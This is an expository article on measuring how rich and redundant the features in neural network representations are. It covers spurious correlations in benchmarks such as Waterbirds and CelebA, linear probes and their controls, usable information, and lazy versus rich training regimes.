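# Measuring the Richness and Redundancy of Features in Learned Representations

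## Representations, spurious correlations and why feature diversity is measured

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a trained neural network computes from an input before producing its answer. An image classifier turns a photograph into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers and then predicts the class from them. Those numbers can also encode the background, the lighting or the sex of the person in the picture. Training data often contain misleading patterns, such as waterbirds nearly always appearing over water, and a classifier that depends on such a pattern fails when the pattern doesn't hold. Whether researchers can repair that classifier without retraining it from scratch depends on what else its representation contains, so they measure how much information is there and how much of it is redundant.

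### The two parts of a classifier

Most modern classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which makes up nearly all of the network, and a final linear layer called the head. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) writes the model as h ∘ e, where the extractor e maps an input x to a vector z = e(x) and the head h maps z to one score per class. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The layer that outputs z is the penultimate layer, and most work on this subject uses "the representation" to mean its activations. In ResNet-50, an image network used in many of these studies, z has 2,048 entries.

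A feature is a property computable from the input, such as bird species or background. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, define it more formally as a function from the input to a number. A property such as bird species may be spread over hundreds of entries of z, and then it matters whether some weighted sum of the entries recovers it.

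The usual way to find out is with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The experimenter freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it, collects the vectors and fits a linear classifier to predict a chosen attribute from them. The attribute can be the original label or any other labelled property. Fitting the probe does not change the network; Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. The attribute's decodability is the probe's accuracy on inputs that were not used to fit it. These held-out inputs are essential because a probe with thousands of weights and few examples can fit even random labels.

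A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can use the information in a representation. Later layers cannot add information about the input, because they receive only what earlier layers pass on, but they rearrange it into a form that such a classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person could not use it to recognize the danger. A sufficiently powerful probe could do its own image recognition on the dump, so we would learn little about the representation from its success.

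The head is a linear classifier on z, so it has the same form as a probe. Training fits the head to the training labels, with whatever correlations the training set has, while a probe can use other labels or a differently composed sample. A feature may therefore be highly decodable even though the head gives it almost no weight. The model's reliance on a feature is how much the head depends on it, and much confusion in this literature comes from inferring reliance from decodability or decodability from reliance.

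### Waterbirds and CelebA

A core feature determines the label both in training and in deployment. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in training, but that correlation may not hold in deployment. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens in the scans, which differ from hospital to hospital. The same problem goes by other names, including shortcut learning, dataset bias and group robustness.

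Much of the research uses two image datasets. One is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs from one collection and pasting them onto scenery from another. Each image is labeled as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. The spurious feature is the background, which shows either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

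CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with attribute labels. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label to predict and the dataset's "Male" attribute as the spurious feature. The correlation between the two occurs naturally in the photographs.

Combining the label with the spurious feature gives four groups in each dataset. Izmailov and colleagues list their sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Validation images |
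|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 182 |

Waterbirds and CelebA are both benchmarks for spurious correlations, but the spurious feature is more predictive in Waterbirds. A rule that uses only the background correctly classifies the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, about 24% of the women in the training set are blond and 2% of the men, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody. A model can use gender to adjust its prediction of hair colour, but it has to rely mostly on other features.

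Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, minimises the average loss over the training set and takes no account of groups. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that average in Waterbirds. Average accuracy hides failures on them for the same reason, which is why researchers in this area report worst-group accuracy instead:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over groups g, of P(prediction = label | g)

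The background-only rule has an average accuracy of 95% on the training distribution but a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it is wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Tossing a coin would give 50% on both measures. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when the smallest group is small. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so each mistake lowers accuracy on that group by three quarters of a percentage point.

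Group-balanced data contain the same number of examples from every group, so the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. The size of the smallest group limits the size of a balanced set to at most 532 images from the Waterbirds validation set and 728 from CelebA's.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, so it cannot be determined from the pixels alone. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with coloured shapes. If shape and colour go together in training and a model learns to use colour, the same network will later do well when the task is to name the colour and badly when the task is to name the shape.

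### Covariance, eigenvalues and singular values

Many measures of diversity start from how a representation's vectors spread out in space, which two coordinates are enough to show. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with one core coordinate, close to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and one spurious coordinate, which is scaled up by a factor of five and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The model also includes random noise and many coordinates of pure noise. Without these, twenty inputs, ten from each class, fall on four points: nine at (1, 5), one at (1, −5), nine at (−1, −5) and one at (−1, 5).

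The covariance matrix summarises this cloud. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, here 1.05 for the core one and 26.32 for the spurious one. The off-diagonal number, 4.21, records how far the two rise and fall together. (Each is a sum over the twenty points divided by nineteen, the usual convention for a sample.)

Because the coordinates are correlated, the cloud of points is longest along a tilted line. The first eigenvector of the covariance matrix points in the direction of greatest variance. Each later eigenvector points in the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, and there are as many eigenvectors as entries in the representation. The eigenvalues are the variances along these directions, here 27.0 and 0.37. The direction of greatest variance is about nine degrees from the axis of the spurious coordinate.

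Singular values of the data describe the same spread. If the rows of a matrix are the N vectors with their mean subtracted, each singular value σ of that matrix satisfies σ² = (N − 1)λ, where λ is the matching eigenvalue. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) use this relation in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. In the example, the singular values are 22.6 and 2.6. The choice between eigenvalues and singular values affects any score that works with shares of the total. The short axis has 1.3% of the sum of the eigenvalues but 10.5% of the sum of the singular values.

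The core coordinate's strength, measured as its share of the total variance, is only 3.8%. Its sign still gives the right label for all twenty inputs, so the feature is perfectly decodable despite being weak. The eigenvalues would be the same if the large coordinate carried the bird and the small one the background, because their calculation doesn't use the labels.

A feature's strength does affect how much a classifier relies on it, though. Methods for fitting a linear classifier tend to produce small weights, either through an explicit penalty on their squares or as a by-product of gradient descent. To produce a score of 1, the core coordinate needs a weight of 1 (squared, 1), while the spurious coordinate needs a weight of only 0.2 (squared, 0.04). Holstege and colleagues show that, in general, the penalty on using a direction is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. If the classifier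 had only these two coordinates and had to classify all twenty inputs correctly, the two exceptions would still force it to use the core coordinate. But a real representation has hundreds of other coordinates, and a classifier can use the noise in them to fit the few exceptions one by one while using the spurious coordinate for the remaining inputs.

### Three kinds of shift

The phrase "out-of-distribution" covers any difference between training data and later data. At least three such differences matter for judging diversity measures, and papers on different ones often use the same terms.

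When a spurious correlation breaks, the labels and the attributes that make up the images stay the same. Wiles and colleagues treat an image as the product of a set of attributes and let only the frequencies of attribute combinations change. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case, in which the training set has only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. The test set has every pairing of these shapes and colours, so it contains no new shape or colour. The model needs a core feature that is still present after training and a head that gives that feature enough weight.

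Image corruption also leaves the labels unchanged, but it degrades the pixels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies fifteen types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The benchmark measures average performance over these common corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst small change an attacker can find for each image. A model can fail this test even if the correlations it relies on still hold, because its extractor may no longer compute the right features from a foggy picture, for example.

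Transfer to new classes changes the labels themselves. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, train a network on one dataset, freeze it and fit linear probes on another. For example, they pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with no classes in common. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, call this a class-level shift, as opposed to a shift that preserves the labels. The original head is not used in this test, and the probe may need information that was not useful for the original task.

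Evidence about one of these shifts does not automatically carry over to the others. Detailed information about backgrounds helps if the next task is to classify scenery, but it can cause errors in Waterbirds. A score that rises with such information could therefore track new-class transfer closely without predicting worst-group accuracy. Real deployments also mix the shifts. Jeon and colleagues point to iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, in which the test images come from new locations and some animals are far rarer than others.

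### What a score would be for

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network can represent the core feature well even when its head puts most of the weight on the spurious one. Repairing such a network takes little compute, because one keeps the extractor and refits only the head on group-balanced data, which amounts to a logistic regression on stored vectors. If the extractor has lost the core feature, refitting the head cannot recover it.

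Knowing in advance which of these cases applies would be useful. Public repositories offer more pretrained models than anyone can test, and probing each candidate takes labels and computing time, so Arputharaj and colleagues examine scores that need only the representation. Chou and colleagues similarly want measurements from ordinary training-distribution data that can predict failure on data nobody has seen yet. They borrow this approach from medicine, where doctors used cholesterol levels as a warning sign long before they understood the mechanism.

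Someone who already has group-balanced data can refit the head and measure worst-group accuracy directly, so they have little use for an indirect measure such as a diversity score. The score is most useful to someone who lacks group labels or doesn't know what the spurious feature is. That person can't check whether the core feature is present, so they measure whether the representation holds many different features and hope the needed one is among them. Zhang and Bottou defend a version of this approach, arguing that no one can tell beforehand which features will be useful on a new distribution. For the approach to work with spurious correlations, networks that score high on diversity before the correlation breaks must also be the ones with high worst-group accuracy after a new head is fitted.

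## What richness and redundancy mean

Counting the features in a representation requires a rule for when a feature is new. For example, three neurons that all respond to water shouldn't count as three features. Zhang and Bottou use linear probes to decide, counting a feature as new if adding it lets a linear classifier predict the label better than it could from the existing features.

### Information that a linear classifier can use

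Zhang and Bottou treat a representation Φ as a set of features. Take a distribution P over inputs x and labels y, and a convex loss ℓ such as squared error or the logistic loss. The cost of Φ on P is the lowest expected loss that any linear classifier on Φ can reach:

C*_P(Φ) = min over w of E_P[ ℓ(w · Φ(x), y) ]

Adding features never raises this cost, because the classifier can give the new ones a weight of zero. If adding them lowers it, they must contain something useful that was missing before. Hence the definitions:

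- Φ₁ contains information not present in Φ₂ if C*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C*_P(Φ₂).
- Φ₂ contains all the information present in Φ₁ if C*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C*_P(Φ₂).
- Φ₁ and Φ₂ carry equivalent information if C*_P(Φ₁) = C*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C*_P(Φ₂).

Two representations can have the same loss without being equivalent. Suppose y is +1 or −1 equally often, and two features each equal y plus their own independent noise of variance 1. Under squared error, either feature alone has a loss of 1/2. Together they have a loss of 1/3, because averaging them cancels some of the noise. Each feature therefore contains information that the other lacks.

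*Conditional probing* (2021) makes the same comparison experimentally. The experimenter fits one probe to a baseline representation padded with zeros and another to the baseline concatenated with the new representation. The difference in their losses estimates how much the new representation adds to the baseline.

Redundancy follows from the second definition. A feature is redundant within Φ, on P, if the rest of Φ already contains all its information. This applies to removing one feature at a time. A feature and its exact copy are each redundant given the other, but deleting both may lose information.

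### Three small representations

A toy example makes the definitions concrete. Let s be a spurious feature and c a core feature, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half, and independent of each other. One can think of s as the background and c as the type of bird, on group-balanced data. Consider three representations:

- A = (s, s, s, 0.1c)
- B = (s, s, s)
- C = (s, n₁, …, n₆₃), where the n's are noise with mean zero and variance 1, independent of s, of c and of one another

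Under squared error, always predicting zero costs 1 for every label in the table below. A perfect prediction costs 0.

| Label to predict | Cost with A | Cost with B | Cost with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s × c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only A contains the core feature, and a weight of 10 on its last coordinate gives c exactly. A probe on C with weight a on s and weights bᵢ on the noise predicts c with an expected squared error of 1 + a² + Σbᵢ², which is lowest when every weight is zero. The same calculation applies to B, without the noise terms. These are expected errors over the whole distribution. On a sample of only 64 inputs, a probe on C could fit almost any labels exactly.

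A also has two superfluous copies of s, so a representation can be both rich and redundant. Removing the copies would leave A's linearly usable information unchanged. C has no copies, but its noise coordinates are redundant when the task is to predict s or c, though not when the task is to predict the noise.

### Why equally good networks can differ on new data

Suppose training could find a representation with the lowest cost that any representation can reach on P. Call that cost m. Zhang and Bottou prove that any two such representations, Φ₁ and Φ₂, carry equivalent information on P. The proof takes three steps:

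1. The union Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂ is itself a representation, so its cost is at least m.
2. Adding features never raises the cost, so the cost of the union is at most C*_P(Φ₁), which is m.
3. Hence C*_P(Φ₁) = C*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C*_P(Φ₂) = m, which is the definition of equivalent information.

Joining the two representations and fitting a new head therefore cannot improve predictions on P. Averaging the outputs of their best classifiers cannot improve predictions either, because the average is also a linear classifier on the joined representation.

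All of this concerns the training distribution P. Suppose that in training every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, so that s = c = y. Then {s} and {c} both have a cost of zero and carry equivalent information, so no measurement on P of how well they predict y can distinguish them. On group-balanced data Q, with the bird still as the label, {c} still has a cost of zero but {s} has a cost of 1.

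The actual Waterbirds data are less extreme, and the theorem explains less about them than one might expect. If s agrees with the label 95% of the time and both values are equally common, s alone has a loss of 0.19, so it is not an optimal representation. An optimal representation would also get the exceptions right, so it would be right on balanced data, which contain the same four groups in different proportions. Real networks fall short of this because they train on a finite sample and can memorise its few exceptions. Zhang and Bottou accept that separately trained networks carry only roughly equivalent information, and their experiments test how much such networks differ on new tasks.

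They also suggest why a single network would not collect every useful feature. A feature that is redundant on P doesn't reduce the training loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't preserve it, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) tends to remove it. It might still be informative on Q. They call this account of training oversimplified, and it is best read as a hypothesis.

### Why mutual information is the wrong measure

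Zhang and Bottou reject mutual information, the standard measure from information theory, because it ignores whether a simple classifier can use the information in a representation. Mutual information measures how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label, assuming unlimited computing power. Since processing cannot add information, the raw pixels already have the maximum, and a network that copied its input would count as a perfect feature extractor.

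The product s × c in the table shows the difference. Anyone who knows A can compute the product exactly, so A has the full one bit of mutual information with it. But the product is uncorrelated with both s and c, and the best linear prediction from A is zero for every input.

*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the problem on the top halves of images of handwritten digits. It uses encoders that are invertible by construction, so every setting of the weights preserves all the information in the image and gives the same mutual information. A linear classifier was right about 85% of the time on the raw pixels, and more often on the output of encoders trained in the usual way. Training an encoder to make linear classification as hard as possible lowered accuracy below that of raw pixels.

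One remedy is to limit the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, choose a family V of permitted predictors and define the usable information in Z about Y as

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest expected logarithmic loss that a predictor in V can reach given Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without Z. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, H_V(Y | Z) is C* with the logistic loss. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, such as decrypting a message.

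The choice of V also matters when comparing representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) calls two representations functionally similar for a label if neither adds usable information about the label to the other. For example, if the label is c, a linear classifier can predict it perfectly from (s, c) but not at all from (s, s × c). The two representations are functionally similar if V includes predictors that can multiply two coordinates, since s × s × c = c. Linear predictors are the sensible choice of V for last-layer retraining, because the new head is also linear.

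### Richness depends on the tasks

Each definition so far compares representations for one label on one distribution. Richness covers many labels and distributions, so a claim that one representation is richer than another must specify which ones. On the list {s, c}, A is richer than B and C because it does at least as well as either of them on both labels and better on one. If the list also includes all 63 noise coordinates, A and C each contain something that the other lacks. By a simple average over the 65 labels, C is far richer, with an average loss of 1/65 against 63/65 for A.

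Counting noise can be fair, since the n's are noise only in the sense that neither s nor c depends on them. If n₁ were the lighting and the next task were to classify scenes by lighting, C would be the most useful representation. The list also depends on the kind of shift. The original label on balanced data may be enough when a spurious correlation breaks, but not when the representation must transfer to new classes.

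Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations contain the same information about a detailed label, they also contain the same information about any coarser label computed from it. (This version of the result uses ordinary mutual information.) Equivalence for bird species therefore guarantees equivalence for waterbirds versus landbirds, though the reverse need not hold. Using the most detailed task, reconstructing the input, would avoid having to choose among tasks, but a perfect representation would then have to preserve everything in the image, as the raw pixels do.

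More recent information measures do not remove the need for a list. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. The paper states that the measure does not guarantee good performance on a particular new task, because it does not account for whether that task needs the structure.

### Decodability, strength and reliance

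In representation A, the core feature c is perfectly decodable, but its strength is only 0.3% of the variance. Whether the model relies on c depends on the head. A head with weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) outputs s, and a head with weights (0, 0, 0, 10) outputs c. Switching heads changes which feature the model relies on but does not affect the decodability or strength of either feature.

Trained networks also show large gaps between decodability and strength. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features at once, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. The network generalised perfectly on both, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance at the penultimate layer and the hard one only around 5%. This difference was partly due to the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first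 narrowed it.

Probe accuracies do not reveal such a difference. In a speech model examined in *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. We can't conclude from these scores that the speaker's identity shapes the representation more, because they do not measure contributions on a common scale.

A probe can recover information that a network does not rely on. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, in which a network receives three integers i, j and k, and its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k. The output copies the second unit. Probes on the other two units recover i + j and k perfectly, though neither unit affects the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that such unused information can be left over from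 earlier processing.

The information a probe can read from a network's activations may differ from the information the network uses there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probes with patching in image networks that count objects. In patching, the experimenter replaces some of the network's activations and checks whether its answer changes. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

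That second mismatch is harder to produce at the penultimate layer, because only a linear head follows it. The head's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so if its average on balanced data differs between c = +1 and c = −1, that sum predicts c better than a constant would. Reliance of this kind therefore implies at least some decodability at that layer, but the converse does not hold.

### Rich representations and the rich regime

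The word "rich" also has an established meaning that concerns how a network trains. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, distinguish the kernel regime, also called lazy, in which the network behaves like a linear model on features fixed at initialisation, from the rich regime, in which the features move far from their initial values. Large initial weights favour the lazy regime and small ones the rich regime. *Get rich quick* (2024) observes that people often define the rich regime as whatever is not lazy.

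Rich training can produce a model that uses fewer features. In a simple linear model that Woodworth and colleagues analyse, the lazy and rich regimes can both fit the training data exactly, but with different coefficients. The lazy limit minimises the sum of the squared coefficients, and the rich limit minimises the sum of their absolute values. Suppose the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and target 2. The lazy solution has coefficients 0.8 and 0.4, while the rich solution has coefficients 1 and 0, so it doesn't use the second input. This helps when the answer depends on only a few inputs, because the rich solution then needs far fewer examples to generalise, but it is a drawback if a later task needs an input that the solution doesn't use.

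*Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this kind of richness that runs from 0 for the richest training to 1. In ordinary classification, the score reaches 0 when the penultimate layer uses only as many directions as there are classes, so the "richest" network has a minimal set of features.

They show that a rich network can generalise worse than a lazy one, using handwritten digits whose first ten pixels encode the correct label in training and a random label in testing. The rich network used ten directions, relied on the encoded labels and generalised poorly. The lazy network, in which only the last layer learned, used the whole image and generalised better. It is also hard to tell from the score whether what a network learned is useful. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.031 with correct labels and 0.034 with fully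 shuffled ones, while test accuracy fell from 95.0% to 9.5%.

This does not make lazy training preferable in general. In the same work, a VGG-16 network reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations during training) put it in the rich regime, and 21.7% without batch normalisation. Which regime works better also depends on the architecture. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* that plain fully connected networks classified images better under lazy training. They attribute this to the sparse features of the rich regime, which make predictions change too abruptly when an image is slightly deformed.

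In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 in regimes ranging gradually from lazy to rich, then fitted linear probes for the classes of CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy rose as training moved out of the lazy regime but dropped sharply at the richest settings. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted versions of its images showed no such drop.

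## Probing for many attributes

If richness depends on a list of labels, we can measure it directly by fitting a linear probe for each one. This set of probes, called a battery, gives a profile with one accuracy per attribute. The approach goes back to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), in which Hermann and Lampinen generated their own images to control which attributes occurred together in training.

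### Building a battery

Their main dataset, Trifeature, shows a single object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. It has 100 images of every combination, 100,000 in all, with the object at a random position and angle. The procedure carries over to other networks and attributes:

1. Choose the attributes and label them. For work on spurious correlations, the list needs at least the core feature and the spurious one.
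2. Train the network and freeze it. Hermann and Lampinen trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older image network, usually to classify just one of the three attributes.
3. Assemble images in which the attributes are uncorrelated, so that colour is no help in guessing shape. Run them through the network and store the vectors.
4. Fit one linear classifier per attribute, with a penalty on large weights. Hermann and Lampinen tried six settings of the penalty and six learning rates, and kept the combination with the highest validation accuracy.
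5. Report each accuracy on held-out images next to the accuracy of guessing, which is 14.3% for an attribute with seven values.

The penalty and the held-out images both guard against overfitting. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted unpenalized probes for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50, each using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, because the vectors had far more entries than there were images. Average accuracy on new images was 81%.

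Averaging the profile into one total hides differences between attributes. Suppose one network scores 100% for colour and 40% each for shape and texture, while another scores 60% for all three. Both average 60%, but the second is the better starting point for recognizing shapes. Attributes also differ in how many values they have, and 60% is much further above chance for 23 possible letters than for a yes-or-no question. When a spurious correlation breaks, the score for the core feature limits how well a refitted head can do, whatever the other scores are.

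A simple check on the full set of probes is to test each one on every other attribute. If shape and colour are uncorrelated in the data, a shape probe should predict colour no better than chance. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports this pattern for yes-or-no probes on the middle layers of two language models, which were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on unrelated ones.

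### Untrained networks and random labels

A probe can be accurate for several reasons besides what the network learned, including the network's architecture. Hermann and Lampinen probed the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and decoded colour perfectly, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. They also tested this layer on images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Their probes identified each of the two letters with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

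An untrained copy of the network is therefore a better baseline than chance. Training on one attribute raised the accuracy for that attribute above the untrained level wherever there was room for it to rise. It lowered the accuracies for the other attributes below that level, though they stayed above chance. If we compared only with chance, we would conclude that a network trained on shape had also learned some texture, when training had removed part of the texture information.

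The probe itself is another source. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from ELMo, a language model of the time. For comparison they built a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

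| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores a tenth of a percentage point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than twenty points higher on the random tags. This is a good reason to use linear probes in a battery, in addition to the head being linear. But the linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right, so it can memorise a good deal. Selectivity also distinguished networks with similar accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version of ELMo whose layers above the word vectors were untrained, but the selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6.

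A random-label control is informative only if the labels are assigned to something that recurs. If every photograph got its own random label, any probe would perform at chance on new photographs. What the labels should be assigned to depends on what a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a language model's internal state from one point in a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, so they use information beyond position.

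Selectivity has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language because it always gives "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb. The best model for the control task is therefore a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked the least selective by this measure but the most selective by the paper's other tests. Part of the problem is that control accuracy also depends on the representation. Hewitt and Liang themselves suggest that ELMo's second layer allows more selective probes because word identity is harder to read from it. Low selectivity is also hard to interpret because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, it doesn't show whether the representation contains the property.

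### How much data the probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of reaching it. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations of n inputs but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first t₁ labels without any compression, which costs log₂ K bits each if there are K classes. Both of them then fit the same probe to the labels Bob has so far, and Alice uses its predicted probabilities to compress the next block. They refit on the larger set and continue until Bob has everything. The total, known as the online code length, is

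L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations)

where pᵢ is the probe fitted after block i. A label to which the probe gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label to which it gave 99% costs about 0.014 bits. The code is short if the probe becomes accurate after few examples.

On ELMo's word vectors before context is added, a large nonlinear probe predicted the random tags more accurately (96.3%) than real parts of speech (93.7%). But the code length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, so the real tags were much easier to learn. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Code length also separated trained from randomly initialised layers more clearly. In another part-of-speech test, the trained layer had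 an accuracy of 97.8% and a code length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the randomly initialised layer.

The number of examples a probe needs matters for repairing a classifier, because group-balanced sets can be as small as the 532 images from Waterbirds. A core feature that a probe recovers only after tens of thousands of examples would be decodable in principle but of little use for refitting a head on so few images.

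### When the probe's own data are correlated

None of these controls detects a probe that relies on the wrong feature. The earlier representations A = (s, s, s, 0.1c) and B = (s, s, s) provide an example, with s as the background and c as the type of bird. B contains no information about the bird except through its correlation with the background. We fit probes for c, first on data in which bird and background agree 95% of the time and then on group-balanced data. Each probe minimises the expected squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of its squared weights, and the sign of its output is the prediction.

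| Representation | Probe fitted on | Accuracy on correlated data | Accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correlated data | 95% | 50% |
| A | balanced data | 100% | 100% |
| B | correlated data | 95% | 50% |
| B | balanced data | 50% | 50% |

When the probe is fitted and tested on correlated data, it predicts the core feature from B with 95% accuracy, but only by using the background. Testing the same probe on balanced data exposes this error, but it also makes A seem to lack the core feature, as B does. On A, the probe fitted to correlated data outputs about 0.85s + 0.02c, so the background always determines the sign. The penalty would have to be nearly fifty times weaker for c to determine it. A probe fitted to balanced data outputs 0.09c on A and is always right. The attributes therefore have to be decorrelated in both the fitting data and the test data.

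A probe can use a correlated feature even when the core feature separates the classes perfectly. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Logistic regression approaches this classifier, under mild conditions, if it trains long enough on separable data. If a probe uses only the core feature, and a correlated feature happens to indicate the correct class for the examples closest to the boundary, adding a small weight on the correlated feature widens the gap. The widest-gap probe will therefore use the correlated feature, even though accuracy was already 100% without it.

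Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured the size of the effect in two language models. One experiment used restaurant reviews with separate labels for service and food. Klein trained many probes for service on data in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time, then edited only what each review said about the food. Among probes of statistically equivalent accuracy on one model, these edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. When the two opinions were decorrelated in the training data, the systematic shift mostly disappeared. The scores of individual reviews still moved noticeably, in directions that partly cancelled out, so balanced data do not guarantee that a service probe is unaffected by opinions about the food.

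Balancing also works only for attributes that somebody has labelled. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used equal numbers of images with and without each object, but they didn't balance the surroundings. To see how much the surroundings contributed, they collected horse-free images that the horse probe had wrongly classified as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to tell these from other horse-free images. They did the same for all 148 objects. The second probes were trained without any images of the object, yet they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

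### Which of two redundant features survives

Hermann and Lampinen tested which features a network keeps when either of two features is enough to predict its training label. They trained the network on images in which shape and colour were perfectly correlated, so that, for example, every triangle was red. They then probed it on images in which shape and colour varied independently.

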